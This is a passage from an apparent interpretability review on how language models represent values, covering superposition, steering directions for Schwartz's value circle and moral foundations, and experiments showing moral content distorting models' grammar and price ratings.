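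Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, even though the features are unrelated.

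Rarity can also remove a feature altogether. When five equally important features were arranged in a pentagon, making one about 2.5 times rarer than the others left it with no direction, and the remaining four formed two pairs of opposite directions. This sudden loss resembles the frequency thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for facts.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One difference is that real models have far more dimensions than toy models. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, and even the small OLMo-2 1B has 2,048. The cosine of 0.26 between care and fairness therefore probably comes from something about the two values themselves rather than from crowding among unrelated features.

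### Features that arrive together

In another set of experiments, Elhage and colleagues linked features in pairs so that both were active or both were absent, although their strengths varied independently. With two pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up perpendicular. Three pairs left too little room for that, so the members of each pair lay side by side. The pairs merged as features became more common, from none when features were active in up to about 5% of inputs to all three at 25–50%. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions.

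A small calculation shows why. Suppose care and fairness have only one dimension between them, and each has a strength between 0 and 1 when present, with all strengths equally likely. The table gives the average squared error for texts that contain at least one of the values, with b set to zero and the directions at their best common length:

| Arrangement | Values always together | Values never together |
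|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Opposite directions | 0.29 | 0 |
| One value dropped | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When the values always occur together, a shared direction preserves their average strength and loses only the difference in strength between them. Opposite directions would make them cancel. With two dimensions, perpendicular directions would reduce the error to zero in both columns.

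A second dimension reduces error more when the strengths of the two values vary more independently. If the strengths correlate at r, the error from sharing a direction is (1 − r)/12. At r = 0.8 the error is only 0.017, so a network would gain little by representing the values separately. Moral text may often be like this, since a very cruel act is often a very unfair one. In this toy setting, two values that appear in the same texts can still have separate directions, but separating them has much less benefit when their strengths rise and fall together.

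In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network ten dimensions to represent two groups of ten features, with all the features in a group appearing together. The directions within each group were almost perpendicular, so the overlap was between features from different groups. If language models worked the same way, care and fairness would be easy to separate from each other but would overlap with topics that seldom appear alongside them.

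Researchers find the reverse with moral foundations. Perhaps the model gains too little from separating them, as in the calculation. Or the foundations may share a feature that is useful in its own right, such as "someone is being wronged". Each foundation's direction would then combine this shared part with a part of its own, and the model would lose nothing from the overlap. Lack of room seems a less likely explanation, because OLMo-2 7B has twice as many dimensions as OLMo-2 1B, but Reblitz-Richardson measured only slightly lower average overlap in it.

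Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that an autoencoder can mix correlated features even when the true features are perpendicular. This happens when researchers let too few features be active at once. In toy data with correlations of +0.4 and −0.4, the sign of each correlation determined how the autoencoder mixed the features. Care and fairness could therefore appear to share a feature simply because they often occur together, even if the model represents them separately. A difference of means can give the same false result when labels overlap in the test texts.

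### Clean neurons and overlapping directions

Superposition also became the standard explanation for why single neurons, the hidden units in a model's layers, seem to respond to unrelated things. When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the superposition explanation was mostly wrong.

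Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one thing. The essay also re-examines a famous example from an image model, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons as if stored there for later use, but no later neuron uses that combination.

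Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for the Gospel writer John. Its inputs would look like a random mixture to someone who didn't examine its output.

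*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if their prediction error is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The study does not test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

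The directions for values could overlap even if every neuron represented a single concept. Hundreds of thousands of neurons add their vectors to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so those vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and the direction for a value probably combines many of them. But if related concepts often share a neuron and unrelated ones seldom do, an overlap between care and fairness is more likely to come from something they have in common than from the arbitrary packing of many vectors into too few dimensions.

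Cammarata also describes image models trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller models had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in the larger models these split into neurons for particular cars. If values behave the same way, a small model might represent wrongdoing as one broad concept, while a larger one represents cruelty and cheating separately.

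### Should independent values be perpendicular?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) argues that concepts that can vary independently should have perpendicular directions, if we measure angles in the right way. Care and fairness meet this condition because an act can be kind but unfair, even if writers seldom describe such acts. On this theory, we have no reason to expect two values to share a direction just because they occur together in text.

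As before, let f(x) be the model's list of numbers for a context and g(y) its list for a token, so that f(x)·g(y) determines how likely the token is. Let u be a change to the context that makes "kind" more likely relative to "cruel". For u to leave the odds of "fair" against "unfair" unchanged, we need

u·(g(fair) − g(unfair)) = 0

So the direction for care among contexts must be perpendicular to the direction for fairness among tokens. But g(kind) − g(cruel) need not be perpendicular to g(fair) − g(unfair), because the ordinary angles between tokens are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every g(y) with Ag(y) and every f(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀf(x) keeps every probability the same but can change those angles.

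Park, Choe and Veitch use this freedom to choose a different inner product, the rule from which we compute angles. They call an inner product "causal" if it makes every pair of independently variable concepts perpendicular, and they show that it also converts directions among tokens into directions among contexts. The version they use is

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀΣ⁻¹w

where Σ is the covariance of g(y) over the whole vocabulary. This is the same as first "whitening" the space, which means stretching and squeezing it until the tokens spread equally in all directions. Lee and colleagues describe the evidence: the directions from male to female, from English to French and from a country to its capital come out perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same inner product as a test, reading values near zero as approximate separability and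 systematic departures from zero as leftover association.

Some inner product will make almost any set of concepts perpendicular, so the theory is informative only if one inner product, fixed in advance, does this for independent concepts and not for others. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies whitening to concepts that should not come out perpendicular. Joy and sadness are opposites, so words for joy should score negative on the sadness axis, but they cluster around zero. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also come out nearly perpendicular, and so do categories in a model whose token lists are random and untrained.

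The post's mathematical reason is that whitening pushes the tokens as far apart as possible. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make every pair exactly perpendicular. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but enough for most pairs to be nearly perpendicular.

The method also relies on pairs of words that differ in one concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts ("king" and "queen" are also playing cards). Values have the same problem, since a story can be about loyalty without containing a word whose opposite means disloyalty.

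Given this criticism, a high overlap between care and fairness after whitening would be informative, but a low overlap would mean very little. Whitening removes nearly all overlap, so even unrelated concepts such as toasters and penguins would have a low one. Reblitz-Richardson measured overlaps using ordinary angles in a model's layers, without whitening, so those results neither confirm nor refute the theory.

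### Do models reproduce the circle of human values?

If directions overlap because values share content, the pattern of overlap should resemble how values relate in people. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this against a later version of Schwartz's circle, which has 20 values instead of ten. For example, it divides benevolence into caring and dependability.

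They assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. About 97% came from a collection of real arguments in which crowdworkers had marked the values, and the rest came from psychological questionnaires. A language model wrote most of the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 generated examples, 89 were valid. The main faults were neutral answers that still expressed the value or differed too little from the original.

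For each value, they used 200 examples to find a direction at the layer where the two kinds of answer separated best. They then subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one and calculated the cosine between every pair. The subtraction removes whatever the directions share, such as the difference between human and machine writing. The results therefore show which values overlap more than average, but not whether the values overlapped before the subtraction.

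The circle supplies a prediction for each pair. With 20 values, each step around it is 18 degrees, so two values that are k steps apart, counting the shorter way, should have a similarity of

T = cos(k × 18°)

Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the way round 0, and opposites −1. Abootorabi and colleagues ranked the 190 pairs by predicted and by measured similarity and correlated the two rankings:

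| How they found the directions | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B instruct | Llama-3.1-8B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotating the activation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Moving it along a curved path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Optimizing on outputs (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
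| No steering, average activations only | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

(The paper's comparison of model families gives 0.37, not 0.50, for difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B.)

A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The match is real but loose, and the circle fits even human questionnaires only approximately. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too small because its calculation treats the 190 cosines as independent, although they all come from the same 20 directions.

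The methods that optimize on outputs start with a direction and adjust it until the model chooses the intended answer more often. Any direction that does this counts as a success, whether or not the model uses it for the value. In Qwen, these directions steered nearly as well as the others, raising the share of value-aligned answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7. In Llama, they raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while three of the other four methods raised it by more than 17. Weak steering may partly explain why their Llama directions show no circle, but the curved-path method gained only 6.6 points there and still had a correlation of 0.31.

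An argument about helping the poor may express both caring and concern for equality. To test the effect of such overlapping labels, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a new set with as many single-value examples as they could find, about half of the total. In Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for autoencoder features and from 0.46 to 0.32 for difference of means. It also fell without steering, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change in the mix of examples may explain some of the drop. Paraphrasing every question and answer made little difference. Part of the circle therefore seems to come from arguments that express several values at once, but much of it remains when there are fewer such arguments.

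Larger models reproduced the circle better. With difference of means, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B version, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. The gap in cosine between closely related and opposed values also grew from 0.19 to 0.39 across the Qwen3.5 models. If related values shared directions mainly because the model lacked room, this gap should shrink as models get larger. Noisier directions in the small models could hide some of their structure, but the trend fits better with models learning the overlap from text.

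Instruction training weakened the match for all four methods that had found it. However, this comparison covers only Qwen3.5-9B, and Yu and colleagues found that instruction training mostly reduced separability in earlier Qwen models but not in some other families. The weakening may result from how Alibaba trains its models.

The circle also appeared in the effects of steering. Abootorabi and colleagues steered Qwen and Llama towards each value and measured how often the models then chose the answer aligned with each of the other 19. They adjusted for some directions being stronger and some values being easier to raise, then averaged the effects at each distance around the circle. With the first four methods in the table, steering towards a value tended to help other values less the farther they were from it on the circle, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.99. With directions optimized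 on outputs, the correlations were between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama.

They ran a smaller test with moral foundations, using 1,200 examples based on Reddit posts. The test follows a revised theory that splits fairness into equality, which it groups with care, and proportionality (people getting what they deserve), which it groups with loyalty, authority and purity. Difference-of-means directions had cosines about 0.10 higher for pairs of foundations in the same group than for pairs in different groups. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues found fairness closer to authority than to care, if many of their fairness texts were about people getting more or less than they deserved. However, six of the seven same-group pairs come from the larger group, so the result mostly concerns that group.

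### Two cultural axes that move together

Schwartz's circle is a theory, so a match with it is only indirect evidence about which values people hold together. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compared models with survey data on two axes from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation.

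They turned ten survey questions into 600 dilemmas set in families, workplaces and the law. One is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. For each dilemma, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option. In a check with 65 Vietnamese respondents, choices in the dilemmas significantly matched direct survey answers for six of the ten questions.

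They found a difference-of-means direction for each axis in small instruct models from Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen), and steered along it. They then divided the movement on the other axis by the movement on the intended one. This ratio would be 0 if the axes were independent, but it was 0.72 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. If steering on each axis moves a model 0.77 times as far on the other, in the same direction, then the two movements plotted on both axes have a cosine of 0.97. Steering on either axis therefore moves the model in almost the same direction.

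The axes are also correlated in survey data across countries, at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this real dependency. That correlation is a reason to expect some coupling in the models, but probably not this much. With both axes on a common scale, a country one standard deviation above average on one axis would on average be about 0.47 standard deviations above average on the other, well below the ratios in the models.

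The two figures are not strictly comparable. The ratio depends on the scales of the survey questions and counts movement in either direction on the second axis. The correlation is between country averages, which can correlate much more strongly than individual people's values do. To compare them properly, researchers would need to express both axes in standard deviations and keep the sign of each shift.

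The coupling also changed with the situation. In Gemma, the ratio was 0.56 in family dilemmas and 0.88 in workplace ones. Combining steering with a detailed description of a country lowered the overall ratio in Llama from 0.72 to 0.53, but barely changed it in Gemma. The overlap between two fixed directions can't explain these differences, so some of the entanglement must come from how later layers use the activation in a given context.

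### Overlap that copies and overlap that misleads

Some overlap between values reflects a real relation in people. Loyalty and authority, for example, also go together in the Norwegian survey. Other overlap is not found in people, as when a model's grammar ratings follow its moral ratings.

An intermediate case is overlap that reflects which values occur together in text but not which values people hold together. The closeness of fairness and authority in most models may be an example, since the Norwegian answers did not match it. If this closeness comes from what complaints about unfairness are usually about, the models have learned something true about what people write, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that someone who cares about fairness respects authority.

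The size of an overlap matters as well as its existence. If the cultural axes are more tightly coupled in models than in people, the models exaggerate a real relation. Models may also exaggerate how closely political views go together, since many people hold some views from the left and some from the right.

Even an overlap of the right size can mislead in a particular case. A correlation of 0.474 leaves 78% of the variation between countries unexplained, so steering that always moves both axes together will misrepresent a country that is secular but puts security first. The overlap can also mislead when judging single acts. Kind acts may usually be fair, but a nurse who lets a frightened patient jump the queue is being unfair to everyone else in it.

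Cases like the nurse's offer the best way to tell whether a model is copying people's judgments or making a mistake. Researchers could write stories with all four combinations of kind or cruel and fair or unfair, then ask people and models to rate each story for kindness and for fairness. If kindness raises a model's fairness ratings no more than it raises people's, the overlap between the two directions does not harm the model's judgment. If it raises them more, the model is mistaking kindness for fairness. Researchers could then steer the model towards care while it rates the same stories, to test whether the care direction causes the error.

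## Does moral charge pull other kinds of value along with it?

Care and fairness often appear in the same passage, which could lead a model to store them along overlapping directions. Kindness and good grammar are much less related, yet their representations also overlap in some models. One possible reason is salience, or how much a distinction changes the rest of a text.

A model gains more from tracking cruelty than from tracking grammatical mistakes, because cruelty does more to change the text that follows. The sentences after "I abandoned my children at a rest stop" may well involve the police, a court or an excuse, but a story carries on as before after a wrong verb ending. Cruelty is more useful to track even though it comes up far less often, since little everyday talk has moral content and every sentence is either grammatical or not.

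Frequency and salience therefore make different predictions. If the more frequent distinction dominates, bad grammar should lower a model's moral ratings. If the more salient one dominates, bad deeds should lower its grammar ratings. (The comparison is rough, because errors are rare in edited text, so a model may see few clear contrasts between good and bad grammar.)

### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

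Cho and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing this. They began with 17 sentences, each about a different action, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd. They wrote four versions of each, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more, for a total of 68. For a second set of 68, they kept the 17 actions and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or a $39,500 Patek Philippe, depending on the version.

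One group of people rated the sentences in the first set for morality and another rated them for grammar, with about 41 ratings per sentence on each scale. The moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.05, as did the moral ratings and shop prices in the second set. Nobody collected human price estimates, so the price test compares the models' estimates only with shop prices. People might also value a watch less when a criminal has it.

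People rated "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −9.57 for morality and 8.22 for grammar, but Qwen2.5-7B rated its grammar −3.77. The model gave a grammar rating of 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for drought-stricken villages, which people also rated 8.22. The paper quotes that sentence with "saving" instead of "savings", and people rated the grammar of that version only 4.95. If the model was given that version, it rated the grammar of a flawed sentence about a good deed higher than that of a correct sentence about a bad deed.

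Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between a model's own moral and grammar ratings was 0.40 in Gemma-3-27B, close to the 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B. For several models, the table's grammar columns show how grammar ratings correlated with human ratings, and its price columns show how price ratings correlated with the model's own moral ratings and with the logarithm of the shop price.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and grammar | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and price |
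|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

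(For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's main text gives a correlation of 0.24 with actual price, not 0.30.) Morality and grammar are separate in the closed models, except in GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The divide between open and closed models is less clear for price. Price is entangled with morality in GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, and less so in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (0.28), but not in the open model Kimi K2.5.

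Some of the price effect may come from the wording of the question. Cho and colleagues asked models for the value of the purchasable good in each scenario, and in one scenario somebody sells counterfeit cancer medication next to a wall clock. The clock is the intended object, but the medication is also for sale and is worth very little. When they added a definition of economic value that excluded "moral or emotional connotations", the correlation with morality stayed significant in only 5 of the 19 models that had shown it. Adding a definition of grammaticality left the grammar effect significant in 6 of 11 models.

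Asking the models to reason step by step before rating had a larger effect. The correlation between morality and grammar was then not significant in any of the 11 models, and the correlation between morality and price remained in only 4 of the 19. Adding a few worked examples without reasoning instead raised the correlation between morality and grammar in 10 of the 11 models (in Qwen2.5-7B, from just under 0.5 to 0.72). So these models can usually rate morality separately from grammar and price, but often don't when they answer immediately.

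### Why the distortion runs mostly one way

As salience predicts, bad grammar had almost no effect on moral ratings, and price had none. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings but only 0.05 with people's grammar ratings. People's own moral and grammar ratings also correlated at 0.05.

The activations show a similar asymmetry. Cho and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value, using 48 good and 48 bad deeds for morality, correct and incorrect sentences for grammar, and expensive and cheap objects for price. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the 68 sentences' readings along the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. The grammar reading depended on both the sentence's grammar and how moral the deed was, while the moral reading depended only on how moral the deed was.

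The overlap between two directions is the same whichever one we start from, but it can have unequal effects if moral content moves the activation further than grammatical content does. By the formula in the first section, the grammar reading is g + c·m and the moral reading is m + c·g, where g and m are the amounts of grammatical and moral quality and c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

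Suppose g and m are uncorrelated, c is 0.3, and the standard deviation of m is three times that of g. The grammar reading then correlates with moral quality at 0.67, because m's contribution to it (0.3 × 3 = 0.9) varies nearly as much as g's. The moral reading correlates with grammatical quality at only 0.10. The two readings correlate with each other at 0.74, close to the 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B, although other combinations of numbers would give the same result.

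Some independent evidence suggests that moral content affects a model more than other content does. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) measured how much each attention head affects a model's answers in 14 open models. Almost every head had a larger effect on moral prompts than on the other prompts. However, Cho and colleagues chose extreme deeds, and milder ones might distort grammar ratings less.

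The price direction does not fit this simple account. In early layers, sentences about good deeds had higher price readings, but in the middle layers of all three main models they had lower ones, with a correlation of −0.80 at layer 17 of Qwen2.5-7B. Yet the models' final price ratings were higher for good deeds, so the overlap at a single layer is a poor predictor of which way a rating will move.

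Cho and colleagues suggest that the overlap between directions begins with the word "good", which writers use for deeds, meals and sentences. Later training may reinforce the overlap by rewarding good content of every kind. The base versions of the three main models already mixed morality with both grammar and price in their activations, so pretraining alone can produce the effect. Salience could explain why morality dominates. The grammar effect could also be another case of co-occurrence, if abusive posts online tend to be carelessly written, but the study does not test this.

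### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, Cho and colleagues reversed it while the model was rating. They replaced each activation x with

x − 2(d·x)d

where d is the moral direction with length 1. This turns a moral reading of 5 into −5 and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. They did it for every token, at one layer at a time. Simply removing the reading, with a 1 in place of the 2, did not have reliable effects.

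Reversing the moral direction in Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers made its grammar ratings agree better with people's. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B also improved on both grammar and price. Moral ratings got worse, as expected. In Qwen2.5-7B, their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

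The models also did control tasks, rating the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of kinds of weather. Reversing the moral direction did not affect these ratings, so the procedure does not disrupt ratings in general. For the main results, Cho and colleagues counted an effect only if the new ratings differed from the original ones and the change differed from the change on a control task. They also corrected for testing many layers.

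Reversing the moral direction improves agreement with people's grammar ratings, which is surprising. Suppose a grammar rating equals g + (a + b)m, where g is the rating without moral influence, m is how moral the deed is, a is the influence of morality through the moral direction, and b is its influence through everything else. Reversing the direction gives g + (b − a)m. If all the influence went through the moral direction, b would be zero and the rating would become g − am. Bad deeds would then raise grammar scores by as much as they used to lower them, and agreement with people's ratings would be no better. The improvement suggests that morality also affects the grammar rating by other routes, which the reversed direction partly cancels. The moral ratings also suggest this, because their correlation of 0.92 fell only to 0.68 after the reversal, when it should have turned negative if the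 direction were the model's only moral signal.

The experiment shows that the moral direction influences ratings of grammar and price. But a direction that separates very good deeds from very bad ones also separates heartening stories from horrifying ones, so the influence may not be specifically moral.

### Rarity, brands and model size

Moral wrongs and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual in text, and a model might give low scores to anything unusual. Cho and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity correlated at −0.59 with grammar ratings, but its correlation with moral ratings was only −0.15 and not significant. After they adjusted for perplexity, the moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.49. The correlation was 0.40 on a separate set of sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammatical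 error.

Grammatical errors might also have changed what the sentences meant. When models repaired the faulty sentences, Claude Opus 4.8 judged that at least 91% of the repairs kept the original actors and actions. Many repairs of the most ungrammatical sentences did not restore the exact meaning, but this happened about equally often for good, neutral and bad deeds, so it can't explain the correlation.

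The overlap between the price direction and morality grew when Cho and colleagues rebuilt the direction from generic objects, such as "famous painting" in place of "Banksy painting". The average of the peak correlations in the three main models rose from 0.30 to 0.71. This rules out brand names as the source of the overlap in the direction. It is weaker evidence about the ratings, because the test sentences still named brands such as Patek Philippe and IKEA.

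Larger models were no better at keeping the kinds of value apart. The number of parameters barely correlated with the size of the grammar effect (0.03) or the price effect (−0.08). The width of the residual stream also barely correlated with either (−0.05 and −0.10), which is more evidence against the idea that values overlap because a model lacks room.

Models pretrained on more text tended to show a weaker grammar effect, meaning their grammar ratings were less entangled with morality. The correlation between the amount of text and the grammar effect was −0.71, but Cho and colleagues attribute this to one family, Alibaba's Qwen3. The correlation between grammar ratings and human moral ratings is 0.04 to 0.20 in the four Qwen3 models and 0.33 to 0.45 in the three Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3 may differ from Qwen2.5 in many ways besides the amount of text, so the amount of text may not explain the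 gap.

Price is also a problem for this explanation. If training on more text were enough to separate the kinds of value, it should also reduce the price effect, but the correlation between the amount of text and that effect is only −0.06. The Qwen3 models' price ratings have correlations of 0.34 to 0.76 with their moral ratings, about as high as in Qwen2.5. A model could still need some minimum amount of text to learn what grammar is, which would fit the frequency thresholds for facts, but that would not explain why morality interferes with price.

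### The foundations are not what varies most

If salience determines how strongly a model represents a distinction, the difference between good and bad should stand out more than finer differences between values. One way to find the most prominent differences is to cluster the model's activations without labels. Clustering algorithms group nearby points, so the clusters mostly reflect whatever varies most.

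Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations of the moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B and compared the clusters with the six foundations using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The highest score at any layer was 0.032, and most layers were close to zero. Yet probes trained with labels had separated each foundation from neutral sentences almost perfectly. The activations therefore contain information about the foundations, but it accounts for little of their variation.

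The three-disc drawing in the first section shows how this can happen. A clustering algorithm that had to split those points into two groups would separate neutral texts from moral ones and leave care and fairness together, even though a straight line can perfectly separate care from fairness.

Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that clustering finds the moral component shared by the foundations is doubtful, because every sentence in this test was moral. A component common to all the sentences cannot divide them into groups unless some are much more strongly moral than others. Subject matter and sentence style are more likely to have divided them, but the sentences hardly formed distinct clusters of any kind. The clusters scored only 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares how close points are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one.

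Pan and colleagues report a similar failure with their climate questions, where clustering without labels did not recover the structure of the values. These two results show that differences between particular values are not prominent, but neither test compared clearly good texts with clearly bad ones, so the results don't establish that the difference between good and bad is prominent.

### Morality or emotional tone?

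A kidney donation is heartening as well as good, and an attack on a crowd is horrifying as well as wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the sentences in both original sets for morality and pleasantness, which psychologists call valence, and the two ratings had a correlation of 1.00 in each set. We therefore can't use these sets to tell whether models respond to morality or to valence.

Cho and colleagues wrote new sentences to separate moral charge from emotional tone. They used 17 morally neutral scenes, from the pleasant (the first warm day after a long winter) to the unpleasant (a dead rat rotting behind a cupboard), and varied the grammar and the objects as before. If emotional tone caused the original effect, the pleasant scenes should receive higher grammar and price ratings than the unpleasant ones.

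Pleasantness correlated less strongly with grammar ratings than morality did in all 11 models that had shown the original effect. Its correlation was less than half as large on average and significant only in Gemma-3-4B. This counts against the emotional explanation, but not decisively. The correlation was positive in every model, and a dead rat is much less disturbing than an attack on a crowd, so the effect should be weaker even if emotion is the whole cause.

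The emotional explanation fits price better. Pleasantness was significantly correlated with price ratings in 8 of 19 models. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.54 for morality in the original sentences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the main example of confusion about price, it was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. An unpleasant detail such as a rotting rat can therefore lower that model's estimate of a watch's price even when nobody has done anything wrong.

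A further test paired good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones. In one scenario, a stallholder has a terrible morning and sells almost nothing, but runs after an old man who has overpaid by twenty. In its counterpart, the stallholder sells out by noon and keeps the extra money. Claude rated both scenarios 5.0 for pleasantness, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. In the new sets, the correlation between morality and pleasantness fell to 0.57 for the grammar sentences and 0.67 for the price sentences.

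In Qwen2.5-7B, the only model for which the paper reports this test, moral ratings still correlated with grammar ratings (0.30) and price ratings (0.46) after an adjustment for pleasantness. The adjustment relies on Claude's scores, though, and if those miss some of the emotional tone, the remainder will look like an effect of morality. Cho and colleagues conclude that the entanglement reflects "moral value specifically". This is plausible for grammar but too strong for price, because both morality and emotional tone seem to affect this model's price ratings.

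Emotion can also distort moral ratings, although grammar and price barely affect them. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added positive or negative emotions to everyday moral situations and had models rate how acceptable the conduct was. In most models, positive emotions raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them. Only one human annotator showed the same full pattern on a sample of 100 situations. If moral content dominates grammar because it is more salient, emotional tone may be salient enough to affect moral ratings.

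### A general sense of good and bad

The shared axis might also be broader than either morality or emotion. Liga and colleagues tested this with pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. The difference was moral in some pairs and concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence in others. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept only the pairs on which most raters agreed.

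For each pair, the researchers copied a head's output from one version into the other and measured how far the model's verdict moved. The ten heads they identified in each model as mattering for moral verdicts mattered about as much for the other kinds of judgment. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Removing these heads' output weakened both kinds of verdict by a fifth to a quarter.

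The same heads accounted for as large a share of the effect on 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, but nobody does anything right or wrong, as they did on judgments of conduct. This held as long as the word "morally" was absent. A single direction also shifted every type of verdict in all 14 models. These models therefore seem to have a general mechanism for judging good and bad, which they also use for moral verdicts.

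The models still distinguish moral standards from other kinds. When Liga and colleagues asked the models which standard a pair involved, their answers matched the annotators' 81–92% of the time. But this information had little influence on the verdicts. In seven of the eight models, removing the direction that carried it reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2–11%, and had less effect, or none, on other pairs.

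A general sense of good and bad would explain why both cruelty and a dead rat can lower a price estimate, and why the moral direction affects ratings of grammar and price but not of animal size. However, Liga and colleagues did not test grammar or price, and two kinds of value can share attention heads without sharing a direction.

### The missing control

Nobody has reversed an emotional direction while a model rates grammar and price. Researchers could find such a direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on pleasant and unpleasant scenes with no moral content, such as the warm day and the dead rat. They could then reverse it while the model rates Cho and colleagues' original sentences, and compare the result with reversing the moral direction. They would also need to reverse the part of the moral direction perpendicular to the emotional one, and an unrelated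 direction that changes the activations by the same amount.

If emotional tone is responsible, reversing the emotional direction should improve the ratings, and reversing the part of the moral direction perpendicular to it should have little effect. If morality itself is responsible, that perpendicular part should account for most of the improvement. If both draw on a general sense of good and bad, reversing either direction should improve the ratings, and the two directions should overlap heavily.

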